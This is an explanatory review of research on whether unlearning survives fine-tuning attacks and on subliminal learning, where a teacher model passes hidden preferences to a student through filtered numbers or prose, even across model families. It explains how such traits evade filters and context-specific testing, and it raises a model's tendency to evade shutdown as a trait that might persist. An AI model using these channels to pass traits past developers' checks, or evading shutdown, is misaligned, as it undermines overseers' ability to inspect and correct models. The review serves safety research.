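
The attack is well suited to facts. After the model has unlearned a set of facts, the attacker fine-tunes it on 80% of them and tests it on the other 20%. The two parts share as little information as possible, so if the model recovers the held-out facts, they must still have been in the weights. The table gives accuracy on the held-out facts, with RMU for comparison. The third set consists of questions about the dates of twentieth-century events.

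| Facts | Original model | RMU, before → after attack | Combined method, before → after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, computer security | 57.6% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 25.9% → 31.6% |
| WMDP, biology | 64.0% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 22.8% → 26.4% |
| Dates | 68.4% | 33.0% → 64.3% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

Guessing would score about 25% on the WMDP questions, so the attack recovered about a fifth of the original model's advantage over guessing on computer security and almost none on biology. General knowledge barely declined, with MMLU accuracy falling by at most 1.3 points from 65.1%. Much of the benefit came from the combination. On computer security, adding the new technique to RMU alone lowered accuracy after the attack only from 54.6% to 53.9%.

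*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents BECON, a method intended to make a model hard to retrain. BECON flattens the loss on harmful material around the released weights, so the gradient is small at each step of an attack. It also makes the curvature of the loss very uneven, which slows gradient descent further. The researchers added BECON to a standard unlearning method on Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and attacked the model with biology text from the forget set. After three epochs (passes through the attack data), accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose from 26% to 51% with the standard method alone, but stayed at 26% with BECON. When the attack used 60 examples, accuracy reached 63% without BECON and 36% with it.

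These are small attacks, and in another experiment the same researchers pushed harder. They applied BECON to Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned it on harmful instructions and measured how often it then gave harmful answers:

| Epochs of harmful fine-tuning | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1.0% | 3.4% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 52.5% |

Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ had a similar effect, increasing the rate from 1.0% to 34.3%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it", and note that two rival defences ended up at about the same level under the strongest attacks. The delay may be useful, but it doesn't contradict Lee's claim, which is about determined attackers.

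The results of Xiao and colleagues are harder for him to dismiss. Their method left almost no recoverable biology knowledge in an eight-billion-parameter model without retraining it, and with a smaller loss of general knowledge than UNDO caused in Gemma-2-2B. That comparison is loose because the experiments used different models and attacks. But the held-out test does not need an oracle, because a model that had never learned the facts should score near chance on them however long it trained on the others.

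That advantage does not extend to skills. Holding out a fifth of multiplication doesn't work, because a model that relearns the rest will work out the missing part. Testing a skill still requires the oracle comparison that Lee and colleagues used. The combined method could be applied to their model that knows English and Korean, which could then be attacked with the same 8 million tokens. Pretraining that model took two to three days on four GPUs, so a university group could run the experiment.

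If the analysis of dominant and minor directions is right, skills should be harder to remove than separate facts. Examples of multiplication have a lot in common, so much of the skill should lie in the dominant directions, which relearning restores first. A tendency to evade shutdown is probably more like multiplication than like a list of dates, because examples of evasion also have a lot in common.

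## How can a trait pass through unrelated data?

Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning with an experiment that needs little more than one language model and many random-looking numbers. Several groups have since repeated it. Nief and colleagues ran about 10,000 such experiments, each taking just under an hour of GPU time, and their procedure is typical.

### The number-sequence experiment

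Teacher and student are both copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with seven billion parameters. The teacher gets a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, instead of training. The prompt begins "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." The researchers then ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers. In an example from Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), *Stronger Encoding of Hidden Signals*, the request lists 998, 799 and 388, and the reply starts 345, 210, 789, 432.

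A program throws out every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest. Some groups filter more strictly. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, had a second model look for numerical allusions to cats, such as 9 for their nine lives or 99 97 116, which spells "cat" in ASCII.

The student starts as an unmodified copy of Qwen and never sees the cat prompt. The researchers fine-tune it on the numbers with LoRA, then ask it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each. Fine-tuning with a LoRA rank of 8 raised the share of answers containing the word "cat" from 9.5% to 39.0%.

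Fine-tuning on any list of numbers can shift a model's preferences, so a careful version of the experiment also trains a control student on numbers from a teacher that had no cat prompt. The transfer is the difference between the two students' preferences.

The effect does not always appear. In the experiments of Nief and colleagues, a teacher with a preference for dolphins had no effect on its student, and Llama 3.1 showed almost no subliminal learning with any animal they tried. Morgulis and Hewitt found that a prompted teacher passed on its preferences to a meaningful degree in only one of the four small models they tested, the same Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results from OpenAI's models, which they fine-tuned through a service whose training procedure OpenAI does not disclose.

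### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the numbers might matter. As *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) restates it, a student that has the same initial weights as the teacher and takes one small training step on any of the teacher's outputs will not move away from the teacher, and will nearly always move towards it.

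The core of the argument takes a few lines. Let $f(\theta)$ be the outputs of a network with weights $\theta$ on the number prompts. Teacher and student both start at $\theta_0$, and training on the trait then moves the teacher to $\theta_0 + \Delta$. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's outputs on the number prompts change by about $J\Delta$, where $J$, as before, records how much each output changes when each weight changes a little. The student is still at $\theta_0$ and trains to match those outputs, with half the squared difference as its loss. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves its weights by

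$$\eta J^{\top}\big(f(\theta_0+\Delta) - f(\theta_0)\big) \approx \eta J^{\top}J\Delta$$

The inner product of this step with $\Delta$ is positive if the student moves in the teacher's direction and negative if it moves the opposite way. It comes to

$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative. It is zero only if $J\Delta = 0$, which would mean that the trait training did not change the teacher's number outputs.

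The inequality holds for any $J$ and $\Delta$, so the number prompts that $J$ comes from need not be related to the cat training that produced $\Delta$. If the teacher was trained with a gradient step on some "love cats" loss, then $\Delta$ points in the direction that lowers that loss fastest, and the student's step on numbers lowers the same loss or leaves it unchanged.

The conclusion also holds for language models, which use KL divergence or cross-entropy instead of squared error. The inner product becomes $\eta$ times the variance of the numbers in $J\Delta$, with each token weighted by the probability the model gives it. This variance also cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the trait training changed the scores of all the plausible tokens by the same amount, which leaves their probabilities unchanged. The same holds on average for hard labels.

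A network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows the effect. Its output on number prompts is $a + b$, and its liking for cats is $a$. The teacher's weights both start at 0, and training it on cats alone raises $a$ to 1, which also raises its output on numbers to 1. A student that also starts from 0 and is trained only on the teacher's number outputs increases both weights equally until they add up to 1, at $a = b = 0.5$. The student then has half of the teacher's liking for cats, although its training included no questions about animals.

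The guarantee disappears when the student starts somewhere else. If its weights start at $\varphi_0$, its first step is

$$\eta J_S^{\top}\big(\,[f_T(\theta_0) - f_S(\varphi_0)] + J_T\Delta\,\big)$$

The term in square brackets is the difference between the two base models on the number prompts. It is unrelated to cats and can easily be larger than the trait's contribution. In the small network, a student that starts at $a = 0$, $b = 3$ has to lower its output from 3 to 1, and it ends with $a = -1$, which corresponds to a dislike of cats.

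Comparing the student with a control solves this problem. A control that learns from the teacher's untrained base has to lower its output to 0 and ends with $a = -1.5$, so the cat training still added 0.5.

The other problem, different starting weights, is harder to remove. With a shared start, $J^{\top}J$ has the same matrix on both sides, so the inner product is a square and cannot be negative. With different starts, the product is $J_S^{\top}J_T$, which can turn a push towards cats into a push in any direction. Suppose that the student's output on numbers is $b - a$ because its pretraining connected the weights differently. Raising that output to 1 lowers $a$ to −0.5, so the student learns to dislike cats even though the teacher likes them. Transfer between such models could still happen, but the theorem doesn't predict it, so the evidence that it does happen needs another explanation.

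### Does the argument survive many steps?

The theorem covers only a single step from the shared start. After that step, the student's parameters have changed and so has $J$, so the inner product could in principle turn negative. Kitkana and Arora tested this in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using a network small enough to measure the inner product at each step.

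The network reads images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It has ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs that stand for nothing. The teacher learns to recognize digits from 50,000 images, using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher, trains on 60,000 images of random noise, and learns to match only the teacher's three extra outputs. Although it never trained on a digit, the student classified 55.28% of test digits correctly on average over 100 runs, with individual runs between 26% and 76%. Guessing would score about 10%.

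At every step, the researchers compared the direction of the student's training on noise with the direction that would have improved its digit recognition. The two directions agreed on 78% of the steps, but only slightly. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.0075. Two random directions among the network's roughly 270,000 weights would typically have a cosine of about 0.002, positive or negative. The small agreement added up over about 300 steps.

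Kitkana and Arora then removed this small agreement by subtracting the part of any training step on noise that pointed towards better digit recognition. Accuracy fell to 10.14%, which is chance, while the student learned to match the three extra outputs just as well as before. This is good evidence that the small agreement caused the transfer in this network. A gentler method, which holds the student close to its starting behaviour early on and then relaxes, only reduced accuracy to 48.97%. The full subtraction requires labelled digits to compute the direction, so a developer could use it only against a trait that they already know about and can measure.

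Brockers and colleagues tested which of the shared weights the MNIST effect depends on. They found that it survives new random weights in the hidden layers, provided the network has enough extra outputs, but disappears when the student's digit output layer starts from different random weights. The theorem's assumption that the teacher and student start with identical weights is therefore sufficient but stricter than necessary, at least on this task.

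### What in the numbers carries the trait?

This theory doesn't directly explain the cat experiment, because the prompted teacher has exactly the student's weights, so $\Delta$ is zero. The two differ only by the few sentences of text in the teacher's prompt. Researchers have proposed several explanations of how that text affects the numbers and how the student learns from that effect.

The earliest explanation is token entanglement, which Morgulis and Hewitt attribute to Zur and colleagues. A language model computes scores for tens of thousands of tokens from a much smaller set of activations, so it cannot raise one token's score without changing others. If "owl" shares a direction with "087", a teacher that loves owls would write 087 slightly too often, and a student that learns to write 087 would also become slightly more likely to say "owl". Blank and colleagues point out that Schrodi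 and colleagues later left the entangled tokens out of the training data and still saw transfer. The students' answers also suggest that a link between single words is too narrow an explanation. Nief and colleagues report that students of a wolf-loving teacher often name the wolverine as their favourite, and that students of a dragonfly-loving teacher often like bees.

Schrodi and colleagues looked instead at the positions where a teacher's bias changes what it writes. Most of the time, a cat-loving and an owl-loving teacher would pick the same next digit. At a few positions, several digits are about equally likely, and the prompt determines which one the teacher picks. Brockers and colleagues report that these *divergence tokens* make up around 5% of the total and carry most of the signal. Nief and colleagues report that transfer stops if the student's training skips them. We would expect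 this from the formula for a training step, because a position where student and teacher assign the same probabilities contributes nothing on average to the student's update.

Divergence tokens tell us where the signal sits in the text, but they do not explain why a slight excess of sevens should make a model like cats. Blank and colleagues offer an explanation based on *steering vectors*. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's activations as it runs, in order to push its behaviour in some direction. They computed one for the cat prompt by averaging the change that the prompt makes to the activations:

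$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,h(\text{cat prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\,\big]$$

Here $h$ is the activation at a chosen layer, and the average is over many number prompts $x$. If the prompt does little more than add this vector, it acts like a change in weights, because adding a constant to a layer's activations has the same effect as changing the layer's bias terms. The teacher would then behave as though it had moved by a small $\Delta$ from the shared start, which would close most of the gap in the theory.

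The experiments support much of this. Blank and colleagues gave the teacher its cat prompt but cancelled the vector while it wrote its numbers, and students trained on those numbers acquired almost no liking for cats. When they added the vector without the prompt, the trait passed to the students. Fine-tuning on the numbers shifted the student's activations in a direction close to $v_{\text{teacher}}$, and undoing the shift along that direction removed more than half of the trait. The rest remains unexplained.

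The vector also helps predict which animal preferences pass to a student. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how often Qwen named the animal when steered with that animal's vector, and how often a student trained on the corresponding numbers named it. The two rates were correlated (ρ = 0.752). For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither steering nor training on the numbers had any effect. Peacocks were an exception, since steering worked well but the student showed no preference for them after two passes through the data, though it did after ten.

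Blank and colleagues also reported a result that matters more for hidden traits. When they steered teachers with random vectors, which have no recognizable meaning, the students learned those vectors too. The students' activations shifted in the right direction, although their behaviour showed no visible trait. Morgulis and Hewitt froze a model's weights and trained a single vector to predict the biased teacher's numbers. The vector they recovered was close to the one that had produced the numbers.

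Tang and colleagues are more sceptical of steering as a predictor. They fine-tuned 102 versions of Pythia-160M to like dogs, trained a student on numbers generated by each, and compared possible predictors of how much of the preference the students would pick up. Steerability correlated strongly with transfer, but so did the teacher's own preference for dogs, which is much easier to measure. The teacher's preference explained 73.8% of the variation in the students' ranks, and adding steerability explained another 0.3 percentage points.

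The two results may both be right. Blank and colleagues compared different animals in one model, which tests whether the model has a usable direction for each animal. Tang and colleagues compared different teachers with the same animal, so the direction was available to all the teachers, and they differed in how strongly training had pushed along it. Of these 102 teachers, 60 chose dogs more than 99% of the time, and this ceiling effect makes any predictor harder to assess.

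Tang and colleagues also asked how much structure in the numbers the trait needs. They collected the first number from each of a biased teacher's 10,000 replies and counted how often each number occurred. Then they took sequences from the unbiased base model and replaced every number with a random draw from that tally. In the new sequences, no number depends on the prompt or on the numbers before it, and the only thing left of the teacher is a slight preference for some numbers over others. The result depended on the model family:

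| Student and teacher | Preferences tested | Share of the original transfer that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Three Pythia models, 160 million parameters | Four animals | 40–92% |
| Four OLMo models, 1 billion parameters | Elephants | 5–36% |

Earlier experiments were closer to the OLMo result. Transfer fell sharply when Cloud and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its replies, and when Schrodi and colleagues did the same with Qwen and Gemma. Both groups concluded that the signal lay in the sequence, which would fit divergence tokens better than a simple tally of the numbers.

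The Pythia figures may overstate how much the tally can pass on. Fine-tuning a teacher to like dogs also taught it to stop early, because its training examples were an animal's name followed by an end marker. The median dog teacher wrote 1.9 numbers per sequence, compared with 12.8 for the untuned model. A sequence of two numbers has little order to lose, and the replacement sequences, which kept the untuned model's lengths, gave the student several times as many biased numbers to learn from. This would explain the low OLMo figures only if those teachers wrote longer sequences.

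Soft labels can contain visible traces of a trait even when the text itself is unrelated to it. Tang and colleagues trained a student on the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position of ordinary text that mentioned no animals. Bear-related tokens appeared in the bear-loving teacher's top ten more than a hundred times as often as in the untuned model's, so part of the trait was visible in the probabilities. When the researchers removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss, transfer fell drastically. It did not reach zero between copies of the same model, which may mean that a subtler channel remains or that other bear-related tokens stayed in the top ten.

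For deference, the equivalent is the small probability of "No" that remains in a complying teacher's soft labels, which a developer can at least look for. The hard-label experiments are more troubling because a developer who inspects a tally of three-digit numbers will find nothing recognizable.

### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning depends so heavily on the details of fine-tuning that it makes an unstable channel for passing on behaviour. Their first piece of evidence is the rank of the LoRA update. They trained students of Qwen at ranks from 1 to 512 and recorded how often the answers contained the teacher's animal:

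| LoRA rank | Cat | Eagle | Owl | Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.5% | 4.7% | 1.3% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 39.0% | 22.8% | 10.9% | 20.8% |
| 32 | 12.3% | 21.1% | 16.1% | 50.4% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 71.9% | 13.5% | 37.1% |
| 512 | 1.8% | 6.5% | 0.9% | 10.3% |

The student's preference for each animal peaks at an intermediate LoRA rank, but that rank varies widely between animals. At rank 512, every student's preference is close to or below the untrained model's. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues updated all the weights instead of using LoRA. They interpret this to mean that a student can fit the teacher's numbers either by memorizing which digits are common or by learning the preference that produced them, and that a limited update sometimes makes learning the preference easier.

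The table shows that testing a student at a single setting can miss transfer. Cloud and colleagues used rank 8 for their open models and reported transfer for only four animals, not including eagles. At rank 128, the eagle students named eagles 72% of the time.

The other piece of evidence is that transfer depends on the system prompt. Qwen's default prompt introduces it as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud, and the students in the table had that prompt during both training and questioning. Nief and colleagues then changed the prompt for the questions only. At rank 32, the wolf students named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the default prompt, 12.9% with no system prompt, and 19.9% with a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT. Even the 19.9% is probably not transfer, because students trained without any system prompt scored between 15% and 19% with the ChatGPT prompt. Students trained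 under the ChatGPT prompt named wolves in up to 97.9% of answers under that prompt and in about 1% under Qwen's own.

The researchers traced this to particular tokens. Applying the LoRA update only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its system prompt restored most of the preference for cats or eagles, while applying it everywhere else restored very little. This fits the steering-vector account rather well. The student needs to add roughly the same vector in every conversation, and LoRA, as Nief and colleagues applied it, has no bias terms to store a constant. The update could instead add the vector at a word that begins every training example, since whatever it adds there is available to all later positions.

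A trait that depends on context in this way would be worse for a developer than one that always shows up, because it is easier to miss in testing. A company that trained a student model under one system prompt and tested it under another might find nothing wrong.

The dependence on context may not be general, though. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared in Qwen when they trained it without its usual conversation markers. But Tang and colleagues found that preferences still passed in base models, which have no such markers, even though the training prompts (such as "Here is a number sequence:") had almost no text in common with the test prompts (such as "My favorite animal is the").

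They also tested the claim about LoRA directly. They trained Pythia-160M students on 10,000 number sequences from a dog teacher or a lion teacher, either with LoRA or with every weight free to move, and either with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or with AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. AdamW scales the step for each weight according to the size of that weight's recent gradients, while SGD applies one learning rate to all of them. All three groups got the same results with AdamW, and they disagree only about SGD:

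| | LoRA, AdamW | LoRA, SGD | All weights, AdamW | All weights, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | Transfer | Transfer | None | Not reported |
| Blank and colleagues | Transfer | None | None | None |
| Tang and colleagues | Transfer | Transfer | None | Transfer, but weaker |

The learning rate probably explains part of the disagreement. Tang and colleagues found that the best learning rate for SGD with LoRA was several hundred times larger than the best one for AdamW, so a group that tried SGD at ordinary settings would see no transfer. However, Blank and colleagues report that they could not reproduce transfer with SGD even with the settings of Nief and colleagues.

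The one success with all weights free is in the setting that resembles training a new model, but the students that acquired the preference also got worse at predicting ordinary text. They had trained for 20 passes over the data, and their cross-entropy on ordinary text rose by 1 to 4 nats, more than that of the control students. A rise of 1 nat means that the model typically gives the right next token about a third of the probability it used to. One of the five dog students at the chosen learning rate ended up no better than a model that ignores context and guesses common tokens. The result shows that LoRA isn't necessary for the transfer, but no company would deploy these students.

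The first-order argument's guarantee applies to plain gradient descent, where the student's step is exactly $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. AdamW multiplies each weight's part of that step by a different factor, so the inner product with $\Delta$ is no longer a square and can be negative. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that SGD transferred the trait and AdamW did not when all the weights were trainable. It does not explain why AdamW transfers the trait so well with LoRA, which nobody has fully explained. Blank and colleagues suggest that a few LoRA parameters have such large gradients that they dominate SGD's updates, and that AdamW's scaling limits their effect.

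Other results also count against a strict link to LoRA. Tang and colleagues note that Morgulis and Hewitt got transfer when training all the weights with Adam, after replacing the teacher's prompt with a trained steering vector. Steering the teacher more strongly evidently makes the student's training method matter less. Tang and colleagues also describe a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by Lawrence Feng, who argues that subliminal learning happens at every rank with the right learning rate and enough data. When Feng trained all the weights on 10,000 examples, he found no transfer at any learning rate he tried, and he got it only with far more data.

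Feng's claim about learning rates is relevant to the table of ranks. Nief and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. With their scaling, a high-rank update probably moves the weights further per step than a low-rank one at the same learning rate, so steps that are too large could cause some of the decline at high ranks. Varying both rank and learning rate on the same animals would show how much.

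His claim about data matters to the company with the deferential model because a student trained from scratch sees far more of its teacher's output than the students in these experiments did. Lee and colleagues, for example, trained their English-and-Korean students on about two billion tokens, with the teacher's full probabilities at every one. A student that starts from random weights also has to update all of them, which would prevent subliminal learning if it happened only with LoRA. But if enough data can make up for the lack of an adapter, updating all the weights gives the company little protection on its own.

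## Do traits still pass when teacher and student start from different weights?

A student that starts from fresh weights does not share its teacher's starting point, which the theorem of Cloud and colleagues requires. Their experiments suggested that subliminal learning does not happen without it. If that held in general, a company could keep its teacher's hidden traits out of a new model by starting from different random weights. Evidence from 2026 casts some doubt on this, though nearly all of it concerns students that had already been pretrained.

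### The early failures

In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues recall that a liking for owls passed between copies of one base model in the original experiments, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The four researchers, three of whom had worked on those experiments, then ran a similar comparison with a skill instead of a preference.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words. This teacher then answered thousands of everyday instructions, and the researchers removed everything related to letters or spelling, which left 11,000 examples. A student from the same Qwen base became much better at counting after training on them. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, an Nvidia model of similar size, did not improve. It scored 9.8% before training and 9.5% after, while a control trained on an ordinary Qwen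 model's answers scored 9.3%. The correct answers in the test are spread evenly from 0 to 10, so a model that always gave the same number would score 9.1%. Nemotron could learn the skill, since two passes through labelled counting problems brought it to 80.9%.

This failure covers one pair of models, one skill and a fairly small amount of text. The untrained Qwen student already counted correctly 27.3% of the time, so the teacher's answers only had to strengthen an existing ability, whereas Nemotron began at the level of blind guessing. The experiment cannot show whether the transfer failed because Nemotron lacked the skill or because its weights did not match the teacher's.

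Positive results between different models were scarce until recently. According to Tang and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues found a few modest cases with number sequences and left a systematic study for later, which Tang and colleagues then carried out.

### Pairs of models that differ in known ways

GPT-4.1 and Qwen differ in their random starting weights, size, architecture, training text and the order of that text, so when a trait fails to pass between them, we can't tell which difference matters. Tang and colleagues used families of open models whose developers had trained the same design repeatedly with planned changes.

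The first family is PolyPythia, a set of retrained versions of Pythia-160M. Some share the original's starting weights but read the same text in a different order, while others differ in both. The suite also includes three "weight-seed" models, which should have the original's data order and different starting weights. When the researchers compared checkpoints from the start of training, they found that the weights differed at step 0 but exactly matched those of the original Pythia-160M by step 1, so something had reset them. The researchers also checked the rows of the embedding matrix that belong to no real token, which training only shrinks slightly. In the finished weight-seed models, these rows were scaled copies of the original's.

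The released models share an initialization, so they can't be used to test transfer between different initializations. The researchers therefore trained two new models with different starting weights and the original data order. They also retrained Pythia-160M with its original starting weights, data order and training code, but on 8 GPUs instead of 32. Transfer between this rerun and the original was only about as strong as between models trained on the text in different orders, probably because small numerical differences accumulated over the run until the two models were no longer close. The theorem requires the models to be close when distillation begins, and sharing an initialization before pretraining does not ensure this.

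The second family consists of OLMo models with one billion parameters, trained on three collections of mostly web text (Dolma, DCLM and C4). The researchers paired Pythia-160M with Pythia-410M to test a difference in size, and with OLMo to test a difference in architecture. The two Pythia models cannot share starting weights because their matrices have different dimensions.

In all of these experiments, the teacher and student were initialized differently before pretraining, but none of the students had fresh weights when distillation began. A Pythia-160M student had already trained on about 300 billion tokens, over 143,000 steps with batches of 1,024 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens each.

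### Counting the students that beat every control

In the hard-label experiments, LoRA students trained on number sequences from fine-tuned teachers, and control students trained on sequences from the untuned model. Because base models complete text, the researchers could measure the probability that each student gave to the animal as the next word, without sampling answers.

Transfer between different models was rare and uneven, so an average over many students could easily hide it. Tang and colleagues therefore tried about ten teachers and 30 to 56 student training settings for most pairs of models. For each pair, they found the highest probability that any control student gave to the animal, then counted how many of the teacher's students exceeded it.

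Some students would beat every control by luck, so the count needs a baseline. If the teacher's numbers carried no information about the animal, it would not matter which run in a group was labeled "control". The researchers reassigned that label at random among runs with the same models and student settings, recounted the students that beat every control, and repeated this 20,000 times. Of the 26,879 Pythia students whose teachers differed from them in both initialization and data order, 5,010 beat every control. Chance alone would produce more than 586 only 5% of the time.

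The gain in the table is the student's probability of naming the animal minus that of its matched control, in percentage points. The Pythia rows cover dogs, cats, lions and pigs, the OLMo rows cover elephants, and the last two rows cover dogs.

| What differs between teacher and student | Students tested | Beat every control | Median gain among those | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: nothing | 6,000 | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
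| Pythia: data order | 12,120 | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia: initialization | 6,000 | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia: initialization and data order | 26,879 | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo: nothing | 1,050 | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo: training text | 2,100 | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo: initialization | 1,050 | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo: initialization and training text | 2,100 | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Size (Pythia-160M and 410M) | 9,600 | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
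| Architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 5,520 | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every row is far above its chance level, so transfer does not require teacher and student to share any of these properties. The theorem's condition is sufficient for transfer, but the early failures had made it look necessary.

The effect is much weaker than between copies of the same model, however. When initialization and data order both differ, the median gain falls from 35.3 points to 0.8, and that median excludes the 81% of students that did not beat every control. The gain also varies by animal. Among successful students, the median gain was 5.6 points for dogs, which is large for a model that initially gives "dog" a probability of about 1%, and below one point for cats, lions and pigs. For the lion preference between Pythia models that differed only in initialization, the number of successful students did not exceed what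 chance could produce.

The largest gains matter more to a cautious developer. One student gained 61 points of preference from a teacher with different starting weights and a different data order. Nief and colleagues' results with different LoRA ranks suggest that it is hard to predict which settings lead to a gain this large.

Sharing an initialization helped in Pythia. Dog preferences passed about 8 points more strongly, on average, between models that shared starting weights but not data order than between models that shared only data order. For dogs, sharing only data order was no better than sharing neither. In OLMo, models that shared starting weights but not training text did no better than models that shared neither. The benefit of shared starting weights may therefore depend on the model family, or on how much two models diverge during pretraining.

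Tang and colleagues also measured nine other animals. In the two cases of cross-model transfer large enough to examine, the probability of "dog" rose by 4.2 and 3.3 points, while no other animal's rose by more than 0.1. The rise is therefore unlikely to be a side effect of training on short lists, which might make common animals more probable whatever the teacher's preference. This was a concern because the fine-tuned Pythia teachers tended to stop early, while the untuned models that taught the controls did not.

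When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, transfer usually peaked after 3 to 10 passes through the data and then declined. Between different Pythia models it was still rising after 20 passes, but by then the students had become worse at predicting ordinary text. So the strongest Pythia results come from students too degraded to deploy. The OLMo students acquired some preference while losing almost no ability, so transfer doesn't require damaging the student.

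### Soft labels cross more easily, for a plainer reason

Transfer between different models was much more consistent with soft labels. Tang and colleagues gave a teacher a preference for bears by fine-tuning it on about 8,000 synthetic documents in the style of web pages, encyclopedia articles and scientific abstracts. Each document mentioned in passing that people are especially fond of bears. The students then learned from this teacher by on-policy distillation on ordinary text, and the researchers excluded every continuation that mentioned an animal. Control students learned from a placebo teacher, fine-tuned in the same way on documents without animals.

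Across ten versions of Pythia-160M, every student gave its teacher's animal a higher probability than its control did. Students from the teacher's own base model had no consistent advantage over the others. The researchers then paired larger Pythia models with one another, Pythia with an OLMo model trained by AMD, and a Qwen2.5 model with a Qwen3 model. In 26 of 30 pairs of different models, the student gained at least 2 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval above zero. In the other four, a teacher with a billion or more parameters taught Pythia-160M. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student gained more than from a teacher built on its own base model.

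Any student that uses the same tokens can learn directly from the teacher's probability for the word "bear", whatever its weights, so these numbers are weaker evidence than they look that starting weights don't matter. Testing whether traits also pass through a hidden channel requires removing this visible one.

When the researchers removed the animal-name tokens from the loss, some transfer remained between copies of Pythia-160M, but almost none remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M.

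This is a single pair of different models, so it does not prove that the other pairs also relied on animal names. It does make that the more likely explanation, so I would not count the 26 pairs as 26 cases of subliminal transfer in the strict sense. The number experiments are better evidence of a hidden channel between models because their training signal contained only numbers and separators, but the effect in them is small.

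The soft-label method is also limited in practice because teacher and student must assign the same meaning to each position in their vocabularies. For pairs from different families, the researchers therefore kept only the tokens on which both tokenizers agreed. A company that gave its new model a new tokenizer would have to train it on sampled text or find a way to translate the probabilities between vocabularies.

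### Preferences in ordinary-looking text

Preferences also pass between model families through filtered prose. Tang et al. credit Draganov et al. and Aden-Ali et al. with showing this in 2026, and point out that prose can carry far more meaning than a list of numbers.

In one experiment of this kind, Gemma 3 12B was told to express love for a chosen subject, such as Catholicism, Stalin or New York City, while answering everyday questions. The experimenters deleted answers that mentioned the subject, then those that a second model flagged as possibly favouring it. Qwen and OLMo students trained on the remaining answers still came to name the subject as a favourite, about as often as students from the teacher's own family.

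The text left after filtering still contained some clues. Answers written out of love for New York recommended more public transit as a response to climate change, and those written out of love for Stalin were full of phrases about forging ahead. Students also sometimes picked up a related preference instead of the intended one. Some students trained on the Stalin data preferred Lenin, and heavier filtering of the Catholic data led students to favour Eastern Orthodoxy.

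Critics therefore prefer to call this *subtle generalization* and to reserve "subliminal learning" for signals that mean something only to a particular network. They argue that any model trained on enough text about the world can learn from the association between public transit and New York, whereas an association between a liking for owls and the number 087 may exist only in one model's weights. The experimenters reply that both could result from many small nudges adding up, and that the main difference is whether the nudges point the same way in every model.

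A developer could in principle use another model to detect clues that are not specific to one network, although in this case the filtering model had been told exactly what to look for and still let through enough to pass on the trait. Claude Opus 4.5, later given a thousand of the remaining answers from each set, guessed some subjects correctly and missed others. A signal that only one network can read is harder to detect but also less likely to reach a student with different weights. A deferential model's transfer data would consist mostly of conversations, which resemble the Gemma answers more than they resemble lists of numbers.

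### Strong teachers and receptive students

Transfer between two models often changes considerably when they swap roles. Tang and colleagues call the teacher's base model the sender and the student's the receiver. Among their OLMo models, the one trained on C4 passed its preference strongly to both of the others, and the one trained on Dolma readily acquired preferences from both. A retrained Pythia-160M, which differed from the original mainly in its learning-rate schedule, passed its preference strongly to the original but acquired little from it. These differences were largest for preferences about dogs and much smaller for the other animals, so being a strong sender or receiver is probably not a fixed property of a model.

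With soft labels, the smallest Pythia passed its preference to every larger Pythia up to 2.8 billion parameters about as well as to itself, but it acquired little from any of them. This asymmetry may be limited to very small students, because among the Pythia models with 1 to 2.8 billion parameters, there was no detectable difference between distilling from small to large and from large to small. It may therefore offer little reassurance to developers, who usually distil large models into small ones.

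To study the two roles separately, the researchers used copies of Pythia-160M saved at different points in pretraining. They fine-tuned teachers from each of 13 saved copies and trained students from each of the same 13 on the teachers' numbers. A simple product describes the results well:

$$M_{ts} \approx a_t\, b_s$$

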